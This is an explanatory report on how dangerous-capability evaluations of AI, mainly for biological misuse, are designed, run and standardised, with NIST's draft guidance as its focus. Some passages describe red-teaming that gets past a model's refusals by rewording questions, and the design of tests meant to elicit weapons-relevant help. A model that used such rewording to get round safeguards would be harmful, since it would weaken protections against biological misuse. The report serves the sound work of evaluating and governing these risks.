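# Standards for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI, and NIST's role in setting them

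## What dangerous-capability evaluations, standards and NIST are

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers, outside evaluators and government bodies run these tests, often before a company releases a new model. The tests usually cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Testers do not yet all work in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The notice was open for comment until March 2026.

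Few people have the knowledge and practical skill to make a biological weapon, and the worry is that a chatbot that explains, plans and troubleshoots might supply part of what a would-be attacker lacks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described this concern as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes another route to harm. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as genetic or protein sequences, could help a skilled user design something new, whereas a chatbot would more likely help a novice with something known. A language model can also operate a biological model for somebody who could not run it alone.

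Most biological research carries little risk to the public, and the abilities that worry biosecurity researchers are also useful for medicine. A large part of the case for testing is that developers who know which capabilities are dangerous can restrict only those. But when Pannu and colleagues surveyed the evidence in early 2025, they found only a few small studies, mostly of language models, each with its own assumptions about which threats mattered. They found no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures.

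### Kinds of test, and what each one examines

The cheapest kind of test is a question set, or benchmark: the model answers a fixed list of questions and a program or a person marks the answers. In an agent task the model gets tools, such as a database and a way to run code, and has to finish a job of many steps with them. Expert red-teaming puts specialists in front of the system to try to draw dangerous help out of it and judge what they get. The slowest and most expensive kind is a controlled trial with people. Researchers assign participants at random to work with AI or with only the usual tools, such as internet search, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. The improvement that AI brings is called uplift, and it is the subject of a draft guide announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the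 US government's word for AI since the autumn of 2026.)

What is being tested also matters. Testers can examine the bare model, which is the trained network with no search engine, tools or output filter. They can also examine a configured system, which is the model together with the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards around it. They can test the safeguards themselves by trying to get past the refusals and filters. Or they can measure how well people perform with AI, in which case the score reflects the people's performance and the model's own answers may not be graded.

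Tests of the same model can easily give different results. Suppose a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed. It gives the right answer when tested on its own but refuses when tested inside a company's product. If the test scores refusals as wrong answers, a working safeguard will be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. (Safety training can make a model refuse even when tested on its own, so developers sometimes test a version without that training.) A persistent tester then gets the answer by rewording the question. But a volunteer who has the correct answer still ruins the experiment, because he has never done the procedure himself. All four results are true of the same model, and a report that gives only one of them, without making clear which, could make the model seem more or less dangerous than it is.

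In comments on a NIST draft about the misuse of AI models, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked NIST to recommend that developers study how well their safeguards work. It also asked for tests of whether general-purpose models can help people misuse biological models, a risk that testing either kind of model alone would miss.

None of these tests measures biological risk directly. That risk depends on how many people would try to cause harm, whether they could get materials and equipment, whether they would succeed at every step, whether anyone would notice them in time, and how well a health system would respond. An evaluation covers one or two of these factors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project requires two independent steps, and AI raises the chance of success at step one from 20% to 60%. If the chance of success at step two is 10%, the chance of completing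 the project rises from 2% to 6%. If the chance at step two is one in ten thousand, it rises from 0.002% to 0.006%. AI triples the chance of completion in both cases, and an evaluation of step one would give the same result, but the chance of completion is a thousand times higher in the first case. These are chances per attempt, so the overall risk also depends on how many attempts there would be.

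Evaluators can't check the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation by carrying out the real task, since that would mean making a weapon. They use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless but chosen because success at them should indicate success at a dangerous one. A proxy that matches the real task too closely can itself be dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to discourage more strongly any close-match tasks that involve synthesising dangerous, transmissible agents. Some of the difference between the test and the real task is therefore deliberate, and a better-designed test would not remove it.

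### What a standard is

A standard is a written specification that many parties follow so that their products fit together or their results can be compared. For example, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both factories make their screw threads to the same dimensions. In the United States, the private sector leads in writing standards, and following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A NIST report on how to judge whether AI standards achieve their aims lists terminology, testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards.

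People who call for "a standard" for dangerous-capability evaluations can have quite different things in mind. Take a simple test as an example: a hundred questions about routine laboratory work with harmless bacteria, each describing an experiment that went wrong, where the model has to name the most likely fault. A standard for it could be any of these:

- A standard test. Every laboratory uses the same hundred questions, with the same settings and marking scheme. Scores are then easy to compare, but everything rests on one set of questions, which may leak, or become too easy as models improve.
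- A standard method for building tests. Each laboratory writes its own hundred questions, but by an agreed procedure for choosing topics, recruiting question-writers and checking their work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft of this type for AI in general ("TEVV" is short for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, and organisations use them to build their own evaluations in place of a one-size-fits-all test. The price is comparability. A score of 70 on one laboratory's questions need not equal a 70 on another's.
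- A minimum performance requirement for tests. Laboratories may build the test however they like, provided that it proves good enough, for example that two experts marking the same answers agree at least nine times in ten. The requirement applies to the test and not to the AI. A level of AI capability at which a developer or government must act is a capability threshold, which is a separate matter.
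- A reporting standard. Whoever publishes a score must also publish certain facts about it, such as the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts per question and how well human experts did. A laboratory could comply fully with a bad test, though readers would have a better chance of noticing.
- A security standard. This covers who may see the questions and answers, where they are stored and what happens after a leak. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST for something in this direction, namely clarity that sensitive information which developers hold back from the public needs proper cybersecurity.

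One document can do several of these jobs, and a standard test would probably not stay useful for long without a security standard. But the jobs need different evidence. Experts can agree on which facts to report well before anyone has shown that a particular set of questions measures what it should.

### Structure, performance and security

Three properties of a test recur throughout the subject, and the hundred questions can illustrate all of them.

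A test's structure is what it consists of and how testers carry it out. For the hundred questions, this includes the choice of laboratory troubleshooting as a topic and the reason for thinking that skill at it bears on any real threat. It also includes whether the model has a search engine and whether its safeguards are on. Other parts of the structure are how hard testers try to draw out the model's best work, which the field calls elicitation, the marking rules, and the people whose scores serve for comparison. Changing any of these can change the result even if the questions stay the same.

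Performance here means how good the test is as a measurement, although in most writing about AI it means the model's score. Suppose the model gets 70 of the hundred questions right. The test's performance depends on whether the model would get about 70 again tomorrow, whether a different laboratory would get the same result with the same questions, and whether a fresh hundred questions written in the same way would too. A test also needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the capability it is meant to measure. If the model reached 70 by spotting which answer looks most like a textbook sentence, the score could be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor measure of its troubleshooting ability.

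Security means protecting the test's contents, the model's answers and the results. Even these harmless questions need protection, because if they appear on the internet, the next model may learn the answers in training, and its 95 would be worthless as evidence. For questions closer to dangerous work, a set of correct answers may also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Results can be sensitive too. If a published result showed that one company's model knows a great deal and has weak filters, an attacker would know which product to use.

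Improving one property of a test can weaken another. Questions closer to real weapons work might be more valid, but they would also be more dangerous to hold. Restricting access to the questions protects them, but it also keeps out independent scientists who might have found that a fifth of the answer key is wrong. Much of the disagreement about standards for these tests is about how to make these trade-offs and who gets to make them.

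### NIST and its AI centre

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and works mainly on measurement. The menu on its long-standing AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), lists services that include calibrating instruments, accrediting laboratories and supplying standard reference materials, which are samples with carefully measured properties that laboratories use to check their equipment. NIST also publishes technical guidance, which companies may adopt or ignore. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model, stop its release or fine its developer, and people disagree about whether any public body should have those powers. Car safety works differently, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. A federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes what it learns and prescribes national standards.

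The part of NIST that deals with dangerous capabilities is a small centre that has had three names. NIST launched it as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) under the executive order of October 2023. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers would remain within the agency. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date of the last change is unclear, but the new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October 2026. The change probably followed from an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders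 US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Under the remit set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and works on methods with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. In addition, it assesses foreign AI systems and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre receives 10 million dollars a year, which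 ABC News puts at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

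## Deciding which biological capability to test and what result would matter

A score on a biology test is hard to interpret unless the evaluators decided beforehand what it would be evidence of. They start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step AI would make easier. Then they identify the step that currently stops that person and the capability that would overcome it. Finally, they choose a task that tests for the capability and write down which scores would be evidence that the AI has it or lacks it.

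NIST's most detailed advice on this is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The institute advises developers to list threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm itself.

### From a threat to a score

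Before writing the hundred questions about failed experiments with harmless bacteria, the evaluators choose an actor. The institute suggests three profiles outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a PhD or similar experience, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. Suppose they choose the lone beginner. A model that fixes routine failures might help him continue past the point where he would otherwise give up. It would add little to what a trained scientist can do, because she can already fix most of those failures herself.

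The institute sorts the barriers that now stop a would-be attacker into technical ones (knowledge and skill), operational ones (equipment, money, time, suppliers who screen their customers) and motivational ones, such as fear of discovery or a belief that the project is too difficult. Suppose people who train laboratory staff report that beginners mostly get stuck when an experiment fails and they can't see why. A student can ask a colleague, but someone with bad intentions has reasons not to. A chatbot could plausibly give that person the same help, though it could not supply a missing incubator.

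The capability to test is therefore finding the likely cause of a failed experiment from a description of it. This is narrower than "knowledge of biology" and broader than knowledge of one procedure. Several existing tests show what a suitable task might look like. In BioLP-bench, one of the benchmarks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists for the company xAI, the model has to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. The protocol contains one planted mistake that would ruin the procedure and several harmless changes, presumably so that a model can't succeed just by noticing what looks unusual. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), consists of troubleshooting questions about real-world protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test uses images as well as text, which may suit the beginner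 better, since he may not know how to describe what he sees in the dish.

The evaluators then decide what each score would mean. Suppose, using invented numbers, that beginners with a search engine average 25 on the hundred questions and experienced laboratory workers average 60. The evaluators might decide that a score of 30 or less rules the capability out, because the model would hardly improve on the search engine beginners already have, and that 60 or more rules it in. If the score fell in between, they would run a harder test. They also write down what the developer will do in response to each result. At 60, for instance, the developer might switch on stricter filters and pay for a trial with volunteers. A score of 59 or 61 would be too close to the threshold to be conclusive, and the evaluators would need statistics to set the width of that uncertain range.

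Fixing these thresholds in advance keeps evaluators from moving them to suit a result. If the model scores 62 two weeks before its launch, someone may be tempted to argue that the threshold should have been 65. Pannu and colleagues want thresholds set beforehand and tied to specific actions, and they want developers to disclose those actions before training and testing the model. The company thresholds they quoted in 2025, both from older versions of company documents, fall short in different ways. OpenAI's top level included "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone create a known threat, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a result qualified. Anthropic's referred to a 25% difference in accuracy on a set of advanced bioweapons questions, compared with using Google alone. That is much easier to apply, but the company had not disclosed the questions, so outsiders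 could not judge whether the threshold was sensible.

The score that counts as "expert level" also varies by test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that human experts average only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model could beat them and still get most of the answers wrong.

A high score on an easy-to-run test may not mean much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied preset thresholds to a range of models and found that most had passed the one for dual-use biological knowledge. It also noted that GPT-4 had correctly answered 60–75% of a well-known multiple-choice set, while studies up to 2024 found that a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet. Multiple-choice questions of this kind supply four possible answers, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

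For this reason the institute recommends cheap tests mainly for showing that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, and slower, more precise tests for any model that the cheap ones don't clear. But cheap tests now almost never clear the leading models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models biology tasks that also required software skills, and every model beat the median human expert. Cheap tests can still rule out a dangerous capability in a small or old model, but for the strongest models they mostly confirm that the slower tests are necessary.

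### Capabilities, pathogen lists and pandemics

Pannu and colleagues want tests of what a model can do, whichever pathogen is involved, such as predicting how changes to a pathogen would affect its spread. They argue against testing how much a model knows about each organism on a list, as a test-writer might do by following biosecurity rules, which have often worked from lists of named pathogens.

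Their main reason is that biotechnology has become modular. Researchers use parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a dangerous trait may not belong to any listed species, and an organism designed with AI's help would not be on a list. They also worry that people who have checked every name on a list will feel falsely secure and stop looking for other dangers. An expert panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that it is futile to predict exactly how a future terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology. US research policy has moved the same way. The 2024 version focuses mostly on experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, regardless of which pathogen the scientists start with.

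Lists do have advantages, several of which Pannu and colleagues acknowledge. A list gives a clear rule that is easy to follow, and it works well for controlling physical organisms, for example through export controls. It also makes coverage easy to check. Two laboratories can agree in minutes whether a test includes all twenty names, but if both set out to test "the ability to predict transmissibility", they may write quite different questions. Pannu and colleagues describe their own capability categories as generic and say that someone still has to turn them into specific tests.

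In practice, developers use both. OpenAI's tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* include one on working with a specific, expert-selected group of pathogens and another on a broad range of molecular biology methods. The company LatchBio sorts the 111 evaluations in its BioSecBench-Function benchmark by type of threat. Pass rates differed more than twofold between types, which a single average would have hidden. Capabilities seem the better basis for deciding what to test, and a list is useful afterwards for checking that the questions don't all concern the same few organisms.

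Evaluators can't test everything, so they also need to set priorities. Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first, including similar outbreaks in animals and plants. A toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread between people can kill many, but the harm is self-limiting, whereas a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading long after its release. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice instead gives more attention to common, smaller accidents.

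By contrast, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that existing benchmarks concentrate too much on sophisticated threats. In their view, attackers with little skill are more likely to try, have more to gain from a chatbot, and can still do substantial harm.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose AI adds one chance in a hundred per year of an attack that kills a hundred people, and one chance in a million of a pandemic that kills ten million. The attack adds one expected death a year and the pandemic adds ten, even though the pandemic is ten thousand times less likely. That is roughly the case for putting pandemics first. But nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and if the true figure were one in a hundred million, the order would flip. The institute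 lists the scarcity of historical data on attacks among the main difficulties. Starting with pandemics seems reasonable because they would do so much more harm, but that is a judgement about severity that no test result could settle.

### Tests for biological AI models

A bank of questions can't test most biological AI models, because these models don't produce sentences. They might output a protein sequence, a structure, or a number that estimates how well a protein will work. Refusals and novice users, which are important in testing chatbots, hardly matter for these models.

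In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute asked the public how to evaluate chemical and biological AI models, as FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reported. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended starting with benchmarks that developers already use to show how good their models are. The leading example is ProteinGym, which was created for purposes unrelated to safety. It collects the results of deep mutational scanning experiments, in which researchers make many slightly altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. A model has to predict the effects of the alterations without special training for the task, and evaluators compare its predictions with the laboratory measurements.

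The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, used the ProteinGym benchmark as a safety test by comparing two versions of their model. They had removed sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins from one version's training data. That version was worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not suffer unduly. Pannu and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, also used ProteinGym for their biosecurity evaluation.

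This is a good way to find out whether removing data works. It is less useful for showing whether a model is dangerous, because it measures the difference between two versions, and nobody has established what level of accuracy on viral proteins should cause alarm. Predicting that an altered protein still works also falls far short of predicting how a whole virus would behave. To check a new design properly, somebody has to make it and test it in a laboratory, which risks an accident if the design is dangerous. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests for this reason.

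Johns Hopkins proposed that NIST build a standard evaluation suite. The suite could begin with a common test of viral protein prediction for models that generate sequences or structures, because ProteinGym already held 217 suitable datasets. Tests of other worrying capabilities would follow, starting with pandemic-scale ones. The government or a third party would run the suite, so that each academic group would not have to invent its own. Johns Hopkins also wanted methods for checking whether safeguards work, and tools for detecting highly sensitive data in a model's training set.

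Reviewers would first decide which models need to go through all this, based on what the developer says the model can do, what data it learned from, and whether its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, then the threshold for reporting such models to the government. (The new administration revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.) Johns Hopkins conceded that automated tests might be hard to build for models with such different designs. Reusing performance benchmarks would also leave a gap, because developers have no commercial reason to measure an ability that is useful only for getting around safety controls. Evaluators would have to write those tests from scratch.

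### What Appendix D advises, and what became of it

The AI Safety Institute's draft mainly covers general-purpose models. NIST released the second version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. The additions included Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse.

The appendix advises developers to rank threat scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the actor could already do, and how likely the model is to get the actor past a barrier. Developers know their models but usually know little about terrorists, so the institute expects government agencies to supply some of the information about actors. Developers should explain how each evaluation relates to the real-world task and why its difficulty is appropriate. Where possible, they should base cheap tests on the results of expensive ones. If a yearly laboratory trial shows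 that one skill made the difference between success and failure, the developer can write a question set about that skill and run it on every new model. When results conflict, developers should lean towards caution, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks a capability is the worse mistake.

A table at the end of the appendix sorts capabilities by their balance of good and harmful uses. It lists laboratory troubleshooting, the capability in the worked example, as "High-Impact Dual-Use", which the institute says may justify checking a user's institution as well as their identity. It lists help with spreading an agent as "Predominantly Harmful", which calls for much tighter restrictions.

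Developers who can't afford laboratory trials can compare their model with one whose risks other people have already studied. If model A helped people considerably in a laboratory trial, and model B scores far lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable. This reasoning is sensible as long as the questions measure whatever made A helpful. Developers could easily assume that they do, although it is hard to show.

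The draft does not set an acceptable level of risk. It refers developers to their own "organizational risk tolerances", so two companies with identical evidence could act quite differently and both be following the advice.

In the Johns Hopkins comments on this version, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) praised the appendix but wanted more detail, for example on which safeguards should go with which level of harm. They also asked NIST to be explicit about the danger of someone recreating extinct pathogens, to which people may have no immunity, and to say much more about accidents. Most people who use these models in biology mean well, so a fair share of any harm could come from a researcher who follows a wrong answer in good faith. Their largest complaint was that the draft repeatedly mentions novel biological agents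 as a threat but leaves out the specialised biological models most likely to help somebody design one. They wanted the guidance to cover the largest of these models.

NIST does not appear to have finished the document. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists its status since then as "processing consultation". *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still calls it a draft in a March 2026 update. NIST wrote it partly to carry out the executive order that the new administration revoked within days of the draft's release, which may have contributed to the delay. Developers can use the advice, but they can't cite it as final NIST guidance.

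### Why proxy tasks are a dilemma

Evaluators have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and the institute distinguishes five ways a test can relate to that task.

| Relation to the real task | Example | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Testers do essentially what an attacker would do | Direct evidence, whether the model succeeds or fails |
| Safe proxy | Volunteers make a harmless agent that is technically similar to a dangerous one | Nearly as direct, if the harmless version needs the same skills |
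| Subtask | Beginners attempt one difficult step of a longer procedure | Failure suggests that the whole would fail; success covers only that step |
| Similar skills | Researchers observe how useful a model is in ordinary laboratory work | Depends on how similar the skills are |
| Simpler task | The model answers general science questions | Failure is reassuring; success shows little |

If a proxy is at least as easy as the real task, a model that fails the proxy should fail the real task too, so failure rules the capability out. The institute asks for proxies of this kind when testers try to get past a model's safeguards. But success on an easy proxy proves little, so to rule a capability in, evaluators need a proxy at least as hard as the real task. Only a proxy of equal difficulty can serve both purposes, and the surest way to get one is to copy the real task closely, which makes the test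 itself dangerous.

Difficulty is also hard to judge from outside, as one of the ABC-Bench tasks shows. Liu and colleagues had models write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software scored most attempts by simulation. The researchers then ran the task in a laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, using a commercial kit and harmless DNA. It worked in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the simulation, and sequencing confirmed the product. Liu and colleagues think the model did better in the laboratory because a person passed every error message back to it until the program ran, whereas it did not always check its work in the simulator. The simulation therefore understated what the model could do, and a safety test that errs in this direction can miss a dangerous capability.

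The human scores on that task also need careful interpretation. Nine experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two of the models scored perfectly. The experts had five hours and had to write code for the robot, and across the benchmark they made both programming and biology errors. A biologist who could easily join the DNA by hand might still score badly.

Hanke and colleagues are more worried about tests that match the dangerous work too closely. The institute calls close-match laboratory work the most reliable evidence, and says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies when dangerous agents are involved. Hanke and colleagues want it to recommend plainly against close-match tests where those agents are transmissible. Such a test would risk an accident and leave behind a written protocol that somebody could steal. They also warn that if a company's testers get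 an alarming answer from a model, NIST's guidance could push the company into doing the experiment to check whether the answer is correct. For transmissible agents their position seems clearly right, since no improvement in a test's validity is worth the risk of starting an outbreak.

Nobody can fully check whether success at a harmless proxy task predicts success at the dangerous one. The institute suggests asking scientific and national security experts whether it would, using several different proxies, and comparing results with what people do with models already on the market. These steps help, but the experts also lack direct experience. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack.

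### A common test or a common way of building tests

Evaluators who agree on a threat model and a kind of proxy could still either share one fixed test or share a procedure and each build their own test. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which Ackerman and colleagues published in December 2025, includes some of both.

They object that the questions in existing benchmarks are unconnected. A model might fail three quarters of a test and still correctly answer the quarter that, put together, explains how to complete a particular task. In another example, one model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions, spread evenly over ten groups, and a second answers 50, including every question in five groups and none in the rest. The second model scores higher, but which is more dangerous depends on what the five groups are about.

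So they began with a map of the whole process, from the decision to attack onwards, limited to bacteria. Ten biosecurity experts helped to divide it into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people without specialist knowledge then wrote questions that an attacker might have at each task. The non-specialists were there because an attacker might not be a specialist either. The project's researchers threw out questions that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside those about terrorism in general, which cut 2,991 questions to 1,361. (They give the task list only to vetted users, since in order it could serve as a blueprint.)

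*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage. The team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based writing, red-teaming and existing benchmarks, then removed duplicates, applied quality checks, and assessed whether each prompt would reveal help beyond what other sources already give. The remaining 1,010 prompts form a fixed test, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark.

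The map shows a developer where a model would help, and if technology changes one part of the process, the team can rewrite only that part. It doesn't determine how much each part should count. The largest category had 279 of the 1,361 questions and the smallest had 30, so an unweighted total over a set like that would give the largest about nine times the weight of the smallest, for reasons unrelated to danger.

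NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 (NIST AI 200-2) sets out a common evaluation method but leaves each organisation to decide what to measure. Its four stages lead from the organisation's objectives to an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the troubleshooting example, an Event might be a session in which the model answers the hundred questions, and a Block might be the accuracy of its diagnoses. NIST asked for comments by 6 October 2026, including on any types of testing that the method handles badly. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thinks the method should be useful to leaders who rely on checklists.

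This fits NIST's general approach. In a 2025 outline for a broader testing standard, NIST said that methods were changing too quickly for detailed prescriptions, and the industry association TechNet (2025) welcomed that. For dangerous capabilities, though, this flexibility leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding what to test. Two developers could both follow TEVV-Athlon while one tests help for beginners and the other tests textbook knowledge. Ackerman and colleagues' method constrains its users much more, because it includes the map of tasks.

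A fixed common test has the opposite strengths. Johns Hopkins argued that its proposed suite would treat developers equally, make results more uniform and let one body keep the tests up to date. The institute's comparison of model B with model A also needs a common test, because both models must face the same questions. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that a threshold on a fixed benchmark may be obsolete within months.

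The sensible arrangement is probably a shared test that a central body rebuilds regularly by a published method, and that developers can supplement with their own tests. The main limit is the supply of people with the expertise to build them. Ackerman and colleagues drew on current and former staff of the White House science office, the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate and several universities, but covered only bacteria. A small developer with the same instructions and no such contacts would probably produce a much worse test.

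## Running a benchmark test and stating how certain its score is

The evaluators have their hundred troubleshooting questions, and have decided that a score of 30 or less will rule the capability out and 60 or more will rule it in. They still have to run the test so that another laboratory could repeat it, and work out how far off the score might be. NIST's main advice on this is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. It covers tests that software marks, often by having a second language model judge the answers.

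### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

Evaluators begin by setting objectives and choosing benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants them to write down how they will use the result, which capability they mean to measure, and whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. For the hundred questions, they would write that the score will help them decide whether to pay for a trial with volunteers, and that the questions are a proxy. CAISI adds that a high-stakes assessment may look at a model's best or worst behaviour. That suits dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again.

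The second stage is running the test. Evaluators design a protocol, write and run the code, track the results and look for bugs. CAISI gives four principles for the protocol: scores should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and the model should have a fair chance to perform well. These principles can conflict, since a prompt that gets the best performance from one model may handicap another. For agent tasks, evaluators must also specify the software that gives the model its tools (the scaffold), the model's budget, and when an attempt ends. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises this part as thorough.

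In the last stage, evaluators analyse the results. CAISI recommends that they report a standard error or confidence interval with each score and limit their claims to what the benchmark covered. A score of 60 on the hundred questions could support a claim about routine faults in bacterial work, but not a claim that the model has "expert laboratory skill".

According to the draft, benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, have checkable answers and stay the same over time. They are less suitable for subjective or changing tasks and for tasks that involve people. For example, troubleshooting questions with one right answer fit well, but a long research plan does not, because two experts might mark it quite differently. NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and it has since drafted guidelines on uplift.

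Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to whether a model performs dependably. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers gave each model every task five times. The researchers want evaluators to measure consistency (whether the model gets the same result each time), robustness (whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). Two models that both score 70% can differ in consistency, because one may fail the same 30% of questions every time while the other fails a different 30% on each run. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally.

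Their concern is mainly with organisations that rely on AI agents, and it applies only partly to misuse. An unreliable model can still be dangerous if its user can try again and recognise a good answer. The beginner in the threat model often can't recognise one, so a confidently wrong model would be an obstacle for him, and an accuracy score alone would not show this.

NIST does not appear to have finished the document. In early December, the centre's publications list on the NIST website showed no final version. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cites the January draft. The guide, which comes from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, builds on NIST's draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice, especially on elicitation.

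### What must match before two scores are comparable

A score describes a system configuration, so a bare statement that "the model got 60" leaves out most of what a second laboratory would need. The main settings are these:

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and the company hosting it | A host may run a compressed copy that performs worse |
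| Reasoning effort | The level chosen and any limit on length or cost | More effort usually raises the score |
| Tools | Search, code, internet access and the scaffold | A search engine may find the answer |
| Attempts | How many per question, and how they combine into one mark | Counting the best attempt gives a higher score than averaging |
| Grading | The answer key, marking rules and any grader model | A lenient grader raises every score |
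| Safeguards | Which filters are on, and how refusals count | A refusal can look like ignorance |

The scaffold alone can noticeably change a model's score. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same biology tasks in three scaffolds. Excluding refusals, its pass rates were 50%, 45% and 43%.

How evaluators combine attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a certain question correctly, it will average 30% over many attempts. If the evaluators allow ten attempts and require only one right answer, the model has a 97% chance of solving the question. If they require at least six right answers, its chance is about 5%. All three rules are legitimate, but they measure different things. The any-of-ten rule suits an attacker who can check answers easily, while the six-of-ten rule is closer to the needs of someone who can't check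 them and must rely on the model.

Evaluators sometimes discover only by accident that they have been using different settings. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI had been running a well-known coding benchmark with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access, and CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

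A report can state its scoring rules briefly and still make them clear enough for another laboratory to apply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives scores on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse high-risk biology requests and answer harmless ones. The developers averaged three attempts at each prompt and then averaged across prompts, giving each prompt equal weight. They counted a response as a refusal if the provider's safety system blocked it or if it came back empty.

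The International Network advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to measure each model's best performance. That is usually the aim when testing for dangerous capabilities. Different prompts may then allow a fairer comparison than identical ones, as long as the evaluators put similar effort into each model. If they spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another, part of the difference in scores will come from the difference in effort.

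### Refusing a question and being unable to answer it

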